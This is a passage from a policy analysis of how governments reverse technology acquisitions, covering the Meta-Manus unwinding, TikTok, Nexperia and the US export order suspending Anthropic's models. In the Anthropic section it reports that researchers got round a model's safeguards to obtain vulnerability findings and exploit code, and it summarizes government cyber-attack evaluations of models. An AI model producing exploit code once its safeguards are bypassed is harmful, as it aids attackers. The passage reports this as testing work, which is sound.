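On 8 January 2026 a journalist asked He Yadong, the spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, about the deal. He replied that the government supported international technology cooperation "in accordance with the law" (translation from Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*). Caixin reported that he also said the ministry and other departments would check the sale against the rules on export control, technology transfer and outbound investment. The NDRC then opened its own security review. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that the NDRC was concerned about transfers of data and foreign ownership of services that operate in China.

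In March, Chinese authorities reportedly barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country. A 2012 law on exit and entry lets government departments stop a citizen from travelling abroad if they believe the trip may endanger national security or national interests. Officials have not said publicly which ground they used.

On 27 April, the NDRC ordered the deal undone. China rarely makes companies reverse a completed purchase, and the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) called the move unexpected.

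The state broadcaster CCTV came closer to giving a reason than the order did. According to 杨's report, CCTV said the government was forbidding companies to "bathe" before going overseas, meaning to shed their Chinese origins and then sell to a foreign buyer. Dylan Loh, a political scientist in Singapore, read the order as a warning that Beijing would act to stop talent, technology, data and capital from leaking abroad, according to NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026).

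### The legal basis and the objections to it

Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports that the NDRC's announcement cited "laws and regulations" without naming any. Because the security review office issued the decision, lawyers such as Zhou identify the 2021 review measures as its legal basis. Those measures concern foreign money coming into China, whereas the commerce ministry had started in January from rules on exports, technology transfer and outbound investment, which concern what leaves the country.

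Meta is a Delaware company, and the public operator of the business it bought was a Singapore company, as Chambers sets out. If Manus had already moved all its technology out of China in 2025, Meta bought nothing in China, and Beijing's real complaint was about the earlier move. Export law would be the natural way to pursue that complaint, but officials would have had to show that the technology was on the restricted list and that Manus had exported it without a licence. A penalty for the export might not have cancelled the sale either. The review measures let officials forbid the whole purchase on security grounds. The officials' case for using those measures is much stronger if the Beijing company still held code, patents or staff in December 2025, but neither the parties nor the government has published enough to show whether it did.

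The timing is also open to criticism. Manus left China in the summer of 2025, and Chinese officials raised no public objection until Meta had bought the company. Meta could reasonably have taken their silence for acceptance. Britain and Germany can also review an unreported deal after it closes, but they publish time limits and let the parties challenge the decision in court, which Meta and Manus could not do.

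Meta said that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). That claim can be consistent with the order, because officials in a security review decide whether a purchase is dangerous and can forbid one that broke no rule. The NDRC accused nobody of an offence in its announcement. O'Melveny consider the timing "hardly accidental", given the competition between the United States and China over AI. A political motive would not make the order unlawful in China, but it would make the next one harder to predict.

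### Why Meta obeyed

A Chinese agency cannot send officers to Meta's headquarters in California, and an American court probably would not enforce the agency's order. Singapore neither enforced the order nor helped Meta resist it. China instead relied on people and companies within its reach.

The founders were the most exposed, and two of them could not leave China. Much of what Meta had paid for was the leadership of a few people who understood the product. Meta could have kept the shares, but it would have owned a company whose leaders could not travel to its offices and had strong reasons to cooperate with Beijing.

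Manus's early investors were also exposed to pressure from Beijing. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, does most of its business in China. ZhenFund and HSG, formerly Sequoia China, depend on investing there. Meta had paid them for their shares, and Beijing needed someone to buy the company back.

Meta also had more to lose in China than Manus was worth. China blocks Facebook and Instagram, but Chinese retailers and game companies advertise on them to reach customers abroad. Meta reported $18.35 billion of revenue from China in 2024, about 11 per cent of its total and roughly nine times what it paid for Manus. Chinese factories also make parts for its headsets and smart glasses. No public evidence shows that Beijing threatened any of this business. Meta's managers could have seen the risk without a threat, and returning Manus for about the price they had paid let them avoid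 it at little financial loss.

A democracy could copy only part of this. British ministers cannot stop a founder from leaving the country because they dislike a sale, although they can prosecute managers who break an order. The travel ban also has a drawback for China, since an ambitious founder may now leave before the government takes an interest in the company.

### From the data firewall to independence

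O'Melveny notes that Meta had already integrated Manus's operations with its own by the time of the order. In June it began to separate them. Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, reported that Meta had put up a data firewall between the two companies and told its staff to phase out Manus, though some links were still active. The founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back.

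A week later, a larger plan became public. Investors including HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent planned to buy Manus back from Meta for $2 billion (The Business Times, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*, 2026). Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. By 10 July, Tencent was in talks to take the biggest stake (Dina, *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder*, 2026), and Meta had stopped sharing data with Manus (China Money Network, *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through*, 2026).

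On 11 August, Manus told its customers about the separation in *A Note to Our Users* (2026). Manus would delete everything some users had created since 29 December 2025, the day Meta bought the company. Those users had until the morning of 23 August to save a copy. They lost access to their accounts for two days and could restore the copy from 25 August. Other users did not have to do anything.

Manus said only that "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions" made the deletion necessary. The requirement may have come from the Chinese order or from American rules that, since April 2025, have restricted bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to Chinese-owned companies. Manus was about to become Chinese-owned, and it stores its data in the United States and Singapore. If users restored their own files, Meta did not have to hand them over.

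On 1 September Manus announced that it had formally resumed independent operations and that its founding team would continue to lead it.

### The current owners

Tencent is Manus's largest shareholder, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). A person close to Manus told Caixin that Tencent, ZhenFund, HSG and others had bought the company back from Meta for $2 billion, and that Tencent had taken the stake Benchmark once held. Benchmark, the largest shareholder before the sale to Meta, did not take part in the buyback.

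Being the largest shareholder doesn't necessarily give Tencent control. Another unnamed source, cited in 杨's report, expected Tencent to remain an outside investor with a minority stake. The source also said that regulators had led the change of ownership and private investors had supplied the money to let Meta leave. Neither the sizes of the stakes nor any board seats or vetoes are public, so outsiders can't apply the tests of control that British or American officials would use.

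Other Chinese investors joined in October. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reports that Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led a funding round of more than US$500 million (the title's figure is in Singapore dollars). Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund put in more money. According to Deutscher, Bloomberg reported in September that the round was expected to value Manus at $4 billion.

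The buyers seem to have done well. *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites an estimate that Manus's annual recurring revenue had reached $400 million to $500 million by June. Meta had paid about 20 times annual recurring revenue in December, while the investors who bought the company back paid four or five times. Within two months, the reported valuation was double their price. Part of the growth came from Meta's own advertising system, but Meta only recovered its money and received nothing for the growth, as often happens when a seller has no choice.

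### What the order could not undo

Manus regained the shares, the brand and the right to run the company. Meta could also be cut off from Manus's systems. Manus deleted records from its own service, but outsiders cannot check whether Meta kept copies of code or customer data from before the firewall.

Reversing the deal cannot erase what Meta's engineers learned. They had almost four months with Manus before the order and about six weeks more before the firewall became public. In that time they could have studied how the agent divides up a task, which methods had failed and what customers were willing to pay for. If they remember the design, they can build something similar without the original files.

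Meta launched its own personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026, a week after Manus became independent. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse began in the United States with a free tier and paid subscriptions. Three weeks later, Manus released a similar app, Cue, which gives each agent its own email address, telephone number and wallet, and lets several agents work together in a group chat. 钛媒体's *刚和扎克伯格“分手”，Manus就成了Meta的大麻烦*, a Chinese commentary, raises the possibility of an undisclosed connection between the apps.

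The timing alone is weak evidence that Manus helped Meta. Axios calls Muse "long-planned", and Meta had a large AI team under Alexandr Wang before it bought Manus. Deutscher writes that Meta increased its work on agents after the purchase collapsed. Meta could have been using what it had learned or replacing what it had lost. By 2026 most large AI companies offered agents with similar abilities. If Manus did help Meta, Meta could also have helped Manus, whose staff saw how Meta works.

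The case can show only so much about frontier AI developers, because Manus was not known for training advanced models. It builds a harness, the software that gives a model tools, divides its work into steps and checks the results. The harness runs on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. Meta therefore gained no valuable model weights from the purchase, and China did not have to get any back. China's order also left Manus dependent on foreign suppliers. The Chinese commentary cites Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX bought in 2026. After that purchase, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with models, and an American supplier could do the same to Manus if Tencent owned it.

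### Other Chinese AI companies seeking foreign money

In April the NDRC said it would examine foreign investment in Chinese AI companies much more closely, especially investment by Americans and purchases of technology developed in China, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. New rules on outbound investment followed by early June. Caixin's Chinese edition presented them as a way to manage the spread of technology and the relocation of production abroad. A founder who wants to repeat Manus's move may therefore face Chinese officials when leaving the country, raising American money and selling the company.

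The inquiry's first effect on founders may have been the opposite of what Beijing wanted. While it was under way, Yang and Osawa reported in *China’s Probe of Meta’s Manus Purchase Sends Startups Scrambling* that some start-ups were considering leaving China or moving some operations to Singapore, though those content with Chinese and other Asian investors were willing to stay. After the order, a late move to Singapore offered less protection. China Money Network reports that Wendy Chang of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, sees the case as a turning point in Beijing's tolerance for companies that get round its rules.

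Since January 2025, American law has also barred Americans from some investments in Chinese AI developers and required them to report others. A Chinese founder could therefore lose American funding even if Beijing approved it. Manus's October funding shows that a famous company can replace that money in China, but a less well-known one may not find an investor like Tencent.

### TikTok and the Chinese export list

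When the United States tried to reverse a Chinese purchase in 2020, China was able to restrict what the Chinese owner could sell. Beijing did not face a comparable obstacle over Manus. On 14 August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's American business. Two weeks later, China added technology for recommending content to individual users to its list of restricted exports. ByteDance then needed a Chinese licence to sell the most valuable part of the business, the algorithm that picks each user's next video.

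The government never enforced the 2020 order. ByteDance challenged it in court, and the Biden administration spent years negotiating over data security instead. In 2024 Congress passed a law that gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok. The law put pressure on American companies that ByteDance depended on. An app store or hosting company that kept serving TikTok after the deadline risked a penalty of up to $5,000 per user, which could reach $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline, and TikTok briefly went offline.

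Trump, back in office, postponed enforcement several times while he looked for a deal. An agreement was close in April 2025, but after the United States raised tariffs, ByteDance told the White House that China would not approve it. The two governments settled the matter only as part of wider trade talks. In the joint venture that took over in January 2026, Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi each hold 15 per cent, and ByteDance holds 19.9 per cent.

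ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm. The joint venture uses it under licence and retrains it on American users' data, which Oracle stores. ByteDance also kept TikTok's American advertising and shopping businesses. The 2024 law had barred any cooperation between the two sides on running the algorithm, and critics in Congress doubted that a licence met that test. After more than five years, Washington had moved most of the shares out of ByteDance's hands and placed the data with an American company, but it had not separated the American service from the technology that worried officials most.

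The same export list could have covered part of Manus. Jason Jia, one of the lawyers in Caixin's April report, said that personalised recommendations and the learning of user preferences might be restricted technologies. In Manus's case, however, Chinese law and the Chinese order did not conflict, and the United States did not use its own export rules to stop Meta from handing anything back.

### Nexperia and its Chinese plant

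Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple chips that carmakers use by the hundred in each vehicle. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company with state investors, took control of it in 2019, before the Netherlands had a general law for screening foreign investment. The Dutch government could not use screening to reverse the purchase, so it tried to take over Wingtech's power to make decisions for Nexperia.

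On 30 September 2025 the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant for emergency shortages. For a year, he could block or reverse decisions by Nexperia's management that threatened supplies. He said he feared the loss of technology and production to China. At the request of other Nexperia executives, a court in Amsterdam suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder. It also put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator. The Dutch authorities now controlled Nexperia's head office, its shareholder votes and its European factories.

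The Dutch authorities did not control the plant in Dongguan, in southern China, where Nexperia packages about 70 per cent of its chips. On 4 October China barred the plant from exporting. Its Chinese management told staff that they could ignore instructions from the Netherlands and began to run the plant as a separate business. Later that month, Nexperia's head office stopped sending the plant silicon wafers, the discs that are cut into chips. Honda cut production in North America because it was short of parts, and European carmakers warned that they might have to do the same.

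China began to allow some exports again after President Trump met President Xi Jinping on 30 October. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, but the court's measures stayed in place. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation of the company and kept Zhang suspended. The Dutch head office and the Chinese plant were still in dispute.

An earlier case involving Nexperia went more smoothly. In 2021 it bought Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in south Wales. British ministers examined the purchase under the NSI Act after it had closed, and in November 2022 they ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 per cent. Nexperia objected, but it sold the factory to Vishay, an American chipmaker, for $177 million in a sale that closed in March 2024. The factory, its machines and its workers were all in Wales, so Nexperia had nothing abroad it could use to hold up the sale.

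### When reversal works

The table compares the four attempts.

| | People and assets within reach | Another state's countermeasure | Buyer or new manager | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | Founders, Chinese investors, Meta's advertising income | None | Earlier Chinese investors, with $2 billion | Full return of the company, but not of what Meta had learned |
| TikTok | American app stores, data hosts and users | Chinese export licence for the algorithm | Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX | Most shares moved; ByteDance kept the algorithm |
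| Nexperia | Head office, votes and European factories | Chinese export ban at the Dongguan plant | Court-appointed administrator | A divided company |
| Newport Wafer Fab | The whole factory | None | Vishay, with $177 million | Full sale after 16 months |

In the two complete reversals, a buyer had the money and no foreign government could withhold anything essential. The strength of the legal case explains the outcomes much less well. The Dutch minister and the American Congress both acted under published laws, but their orders stalled when they needed China's cooperation. China's legal argument over Manus was the most doubtful of the four, yet its order succeeded within about four months.

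An official planning to unwind an acquisition should ask who would have to cooperate and what would happen if any of them refused. They may include founders, suppliers of computing power, a factory abroad or a foreign licensing office. If another government can stop one of them from cooperating, a negotiated settlement is more likely than a clean reversal, and the official may do better to start negotiating early.

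Governments need to act faster to reverse the purchase of an AI developer than that of a factory. Suppose the American company bought the invented London lab without notifying the government, because its lawyers decided that a general-purpose model was outside the British list, and ministers call in the deal four months later. If the lab's model has a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, the weights fill two terabytes, which the parent could copy to California in under half an hour over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. During those four months, it could also have used the model's answers to train its own systems and moved the best researchers to its own teams.

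The NSI Act lets ministers make an interim order while they assess a deal, to stop the parties taking steps that would be hard to undo. If the target is an AI developer, ministers should make the order on the first day of the assessment. It could require the parent to leave the weights and training code where they are, keep the two companies' staff and systems apart, and preserve the access records. If the parent has already moved the weights, ministers can order it to delete them, but an inspector cannot prove that no copy survives. The access records might still show when the weights were copied and who had access.

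Unwinding a deal can still restore a host state's influence over the lab's next model, because managers in London would again decide how to train, test and release it. It is therefore a better remedy when a friendly buyer has taken over decisions than when a hostile one has copied the technology. China's main worry about Manus was probably the loss of technology, so the order may have been more useful as a warning to other founders than as a way to recover what Meta had seen.

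The London lab would also need a new owner. Tencent and its partners could afford Manus, and Vishay, already a chipmaker, wanted the Newport factory. Few British investors could pay £3 billion for a lab with £20 million in sales and then fund its next model. If ministers forced a sale without a British buyer ready, the lab might well go to another American company.

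## Using powers that do not depend on ownership

On 12 June 2026 the United States put two frontier models out of use worldwide by sending their developer, Anthropic, a letter about exports. It did so without buying a share or blocking or reversing a sale. Governments also have powers over their investors' spending abroad, over products sold in their markets and over data centres. A state keeps some of these powers after a foreign company has bought its leading developer.

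### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers got round Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government acted after learning of their report.

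Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note by the law firm Spencer Fane.

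American export control usually works through published lists of goods, technologies and customers. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, can also send one company a private "is informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence for something the lists would allow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. BIS doesn't have to consult the public first. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that BIS didn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments either, according to S&P Global (2026).

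The order covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a US address doesn't show whether the user is a citizen or permanent resident. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

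On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. He withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. As Spencer Fane notes, the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, and set no criteria for doing so.

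Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, as well as staff and computing power to help test them before release. In 18 days, the US government gained a say in when to release a model and who may test it first, two of the six decisions that DeepMind's founders once made by themselves.

It is less clear that the danger justified the order. Anthropic reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. More than 80 cyber security executives said in an open letter that the threat was overstated. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also gives the government's side. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Kessler told Congress that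 the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. But according to Anthropic, the government's testing centre later agreed that both the original and the new safeguards were extremely strong, which makes the emergency harder to explain.

### Whether using a model is an export

The order relied partly on the deemed export rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. An American company that shows controlled chip designs to a French engineer in Texas has exported them to France.

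The rule suits model weights fairly well, because an engineer with a copy of the weights has the technology itself. It suits ordinary chatbot use badly, because the user receives only an answer while the weights stay on the developer's servers. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software from abroad is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

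The Harvard essay also compares access to a model with access to ordinary software. The deemed export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. The government could answer that rivals can copy a model's abilities by distillation, training their own model on its answers. But distillation, like recovering source code, is slow and incomplete, so it is hard to see why giving access to a model should count as a release when sharing object code does not.

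Rozenshtein offers the government a different argument. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model's answer helps someone build a controlled hacking tool, the answer might count as technology. That could justify banning certain answers. But Lutnick's letter restricted entire models and did not name any controlled item they would help make.

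The letter cited two legal powers. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some reason to worry about those users, but knows of no earlier case in which the department used this power against every foreigner in every country.

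Members of Congress also questioned the procedure. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether the department had followed the public notice and interagency steps that the law requires for emerging technologies, and whether it had tested other developers' models by the same standard.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Because Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, the court may never rule on the order's legality. Despite the legal doubts, Anthropic obeyed within hours while disagreeing publicly, because a developer that challenges such an order has to switch off its model while it waits for a judge, or risk prosecution.

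Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally rescinded most of the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, including the control list entry for model weights. That entry had been the best reason to treat the weights of very large models as a critical technology for CFIUS, so a foreign buyer of an American developer is now less likely to have to file. The rescission also leaves the department with no published rule on frontier models, and it would probably have to use another private letter to restrict one.

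### An American-owned lab in London

The US government already had jurisdiction over Anthropic, so it did not need to own shares in the company. Suppose the American company that offered £3 billion for the hypothetical London lab now owns it and receives a similar order.

If the model runs on the parent's American servers, the order would cut off the lab completely. Its British engineers are foreign nationals, and the lab is a foreign person because the regulations include companies that are not incorporated in the United States. The parent would therefore need a licence to share the model with its own subsidiary. The June order also covered "deemed reexport", according to the wording of the withdrawal letter in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A deemed re-export happens when someone outside the United States passes controlled American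 technology to a citizen of a third country, such as an Indian engineer in the London office.

The order would have less legal force over a model that the lab had trained in London, on British machines and with its own code. American export rules apply to technology from the United States, even abroad, and to some foreign products made with controlled American technology, so a model built entirely in Britain might fall outside them. After a sale, though, few models would stay that separate, because the lab would probably share code with its parent and train on the parent's computers. American officials could also put pressure on the parent's directors, who can instruct the lab's managers and dismiss them if they refuse.

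Under the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, British ministers can forbid businesses in Britain to obey foreign orders that would damage British trading interests. They used it in 1982, when the United States tried to stop foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. One of the companies, John Brown, had built its turbines in Scotland, so it could ship them despite the American restrictions. The United States lifted the restrictions that November. The same law would give the lab's managers a reason to keep running a model whose weights were in Britain, but the British government could not switch on a model stored in California.

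British ministers could add the weights of frontier models to the UK's export control list. Copying the lab's weights to California would then require a licence, whoever owned the lab. This would work best if done before any copy left the country, and it would not stop the parent from training the next model in the United States.

*The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) argues that Europeans should not see the June order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at them, since it may have been a real security measure or a mistaken one. That makes a hostile order from Washington against Britain seem less likely, but British users still lost the models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without a leading developer negotiate guarantees of access in advance. Britain would have more to offer in such a negotiation if some of the weights or the people who improve them were still in London.

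### American bills to block dangerous models

Congress has been considering clearer powers. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' use of American technology over the internet. The bill suggests that many members thought BIS did not yet have that power, which Lutnick used five months later.

Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a voluntary scheme that lets developers show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. The executive order creating the scheme ruled out any compulsory licence for AI models. But Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they stayed out of the scheme. After the June order, developers may not feel free to refuse to take part.

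Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects to the order but accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models if it does so under a clear and fair law. Three proposals in Congress, including Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026. None had become law by 4 December.

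Two of the proposals would involve the government at an early stage. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

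If Congress passed any of these bills, American regulators would gain power over the release of models that an American parent had developed in London. British ministers could argue for a different decision, but they would have no formal say in it.

### Limits on American investment abroad

Outbound investment controls restrict what a state's own investors may buy in other countries. An experienced investor brings advice, contacts and customers as well as money, and the American government does not want Chinese AI companies to have that help.

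The current programme began on 2 January 2025. Its AI rules depend on what a system is for and how many operations its training took:

| Chinese company's AI system | American investor |
|---|---|
| More than 10^25 training operations | May not invest |
| More than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | May not invest |
| Intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | May not invest in most cases |
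| More than 10^23 operations, or intended for cyber security or controlling robots | Must report the investment, if no ban applies |

In December 2025 Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which also extended it to more technologies and countries, including Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed rules to carry out the Act. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026), they would ban investment in a covered company that develops any AI system, or "super intelligence system" in the Treasury's term.

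The proposed rule drops the computing thresholds because the technology changes too fast for any single number to separate advanced models from ordinary ones for long, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026). The new definition includes anything that runs on a model, such as agents, industrial robots and drones. ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) reports that the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. The Treasury is taking comments until 7 December, and the law requires a final rule by 13 March 2027.

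The proposal would also close a gap that Manus exposed. Rhodium reports that the Treasury struggled to justify its review of Benchmark's investment after Manus moved its legal seat to Singapore. Under the proposed rule, a company would count as Chinese if a Chinese citizen could direct its management, by contract or otherwise. The Treasury would also consider where the company did most of its business, whatever its formal headquarters. Manus had Chinese founders and sold an AI agent, so the rule would probably have barred American investors even after the move.

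So far the programme has been small. The US Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) counts about 100 reports of investments in the programme's first 21 months. In July 2026 the Treasury fined an American company $200,000 because a subsidiary had invested $92,500 in a Chinese AI and robotics company without reporting it. A fine of more than twice the investment should get investors' attention. The low number of reports could mean that investors are avoiding China or that they are not reporting their investments.

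A Chinese developer can also find money elsewhere, as Manus did in October. The proposed rule would reach a little further by requiring American executives at foreign companies to report certain deals they knowingly direct, so an American partner at a London fund might have to report a deal to the US government. Rhodium expects the United States to press its trading partners to adopt similar rules.

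Britain could restrict its own investors in the same way. Controls on outbound investment can keep British money and expertise from a rival, but they give ministers no influence over how the American parent of an acquired British lab tests or releases a model.

### Duties on anyone who sells in the market

A state can regulate a product sold to its residents even if the developer's owners, staff and computers are all abroad. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, so Google has the same duties as the French developer Mistral. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU whom officials can contact.

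All these developers must document how they built their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The developer of a model with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations, has further duties. It must:

- tell the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will
- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
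- assess and reduce serious risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and the machines that hold it against theft and attack

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, and developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, with revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, that would be roughly $12 billion.

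The Act therefore gives the EU a say in several of the decisions that passed to Google when it bought DeepMind, including those about testing and protecting the weights, without any EU country needing to own part of DeepMind. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report in March 2025, the Act's duties had not yet started and British lawmakers could only protest. The Commission could now demand the developer's test results and fine it for withholding them, though the Act does not require developers to publish a full safety report.

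Developers can still release a model without the Commission's approval, so officials may discover a problem only after millions of people have begun using it. A developer can also stay out of the market. In July 2024 Meta decided not to offer its next models for images and text in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The rules also largely exclude models exclusively for military use and models that a company uses only internally. A developer could therefore use its most capable model to design the next one for months before the duties applied. An order to withdraw a model from Europe would leave it running everywhere else.

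Parliament could pass a similar law for Britain, and Google would have to comply because it sells there. Losing British customers would be a weaker threat than losing European ones, since Britain has about 70 million people and the EU about 450 million. But a developer that already tests its models for the EU could give Britain the same results at little extra cost. Britain would gain most by asking for something European law does not guarantee, such as access for its testers before release.

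### Testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on what developers will share. Voluntary sharing can work well. Anthropic reports that the institute, the US government and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

The June order showed how easily another government can interrupt such an agreement. Three days after the launch, Anthropic needed an American licence to let the institute's British staff use the model they had just helped to test. A contract between the institute and Anthropic could not have prevented this, because export law overrides private agreements.

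Testers can also examine models that a developer offers to the public. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint assessment that the British institute and its American counterpart published on 23 July. In one test, the model had to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts, while the best closed models finished six or seven times. It did not take full control of a browser engine in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20 on average. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would have found those models less capable of attacks.

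A government can learn from these results what its networks may soon face and how far ahead the best closed models are. But the results gave the British institute no power to delay the publication of the weights. Testing can change a release only if the developer wants the testers' approval or fears what the government will do without it. American developers now have more reason to fear their own government than the British one.

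### Authority over data centres

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling. A government can inspect a data centre in its territory, make the operator report large training runs and, if the law allows it, order the operator to stop serving a customer. The operator's home state may also be able to give it orders about data centres it runs abroad.

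Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often that happens outside the United States. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, a standard question about computing projects in each of 193 countries, and searched manually where it found nothing. They checked the sources by hand and recorded 26 details about each project, including its operator. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, representing $360 billion of existing and planned investment.

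| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company in another country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The study combines these figures with an outside estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48 per cent of the capacity elsewhere, the US government could claim jurisdiction over about 76 per cent of the total. For AI data centres, the share is 80 per cent.

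Both results are rough. The calculation counts planned projects that may never open and includes little data on China, where many data centres have no American operator. But some of the unidentified operators are probably American, and American companies account for about 75 per cent of the investment in projects with a known operator. Even where Washington has a legal claim, a host state could tell the operator to ignore an American order.

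If the London lab remained independent but rented computers from an American cloud company, the US government could order that company to stop serving it. British ministers could also give orders to the operator of the computers, as long as the machines were in Britain. If the lab were acquired and moved its training to another country, ministers would need that country's help or an agreement with the new owner.

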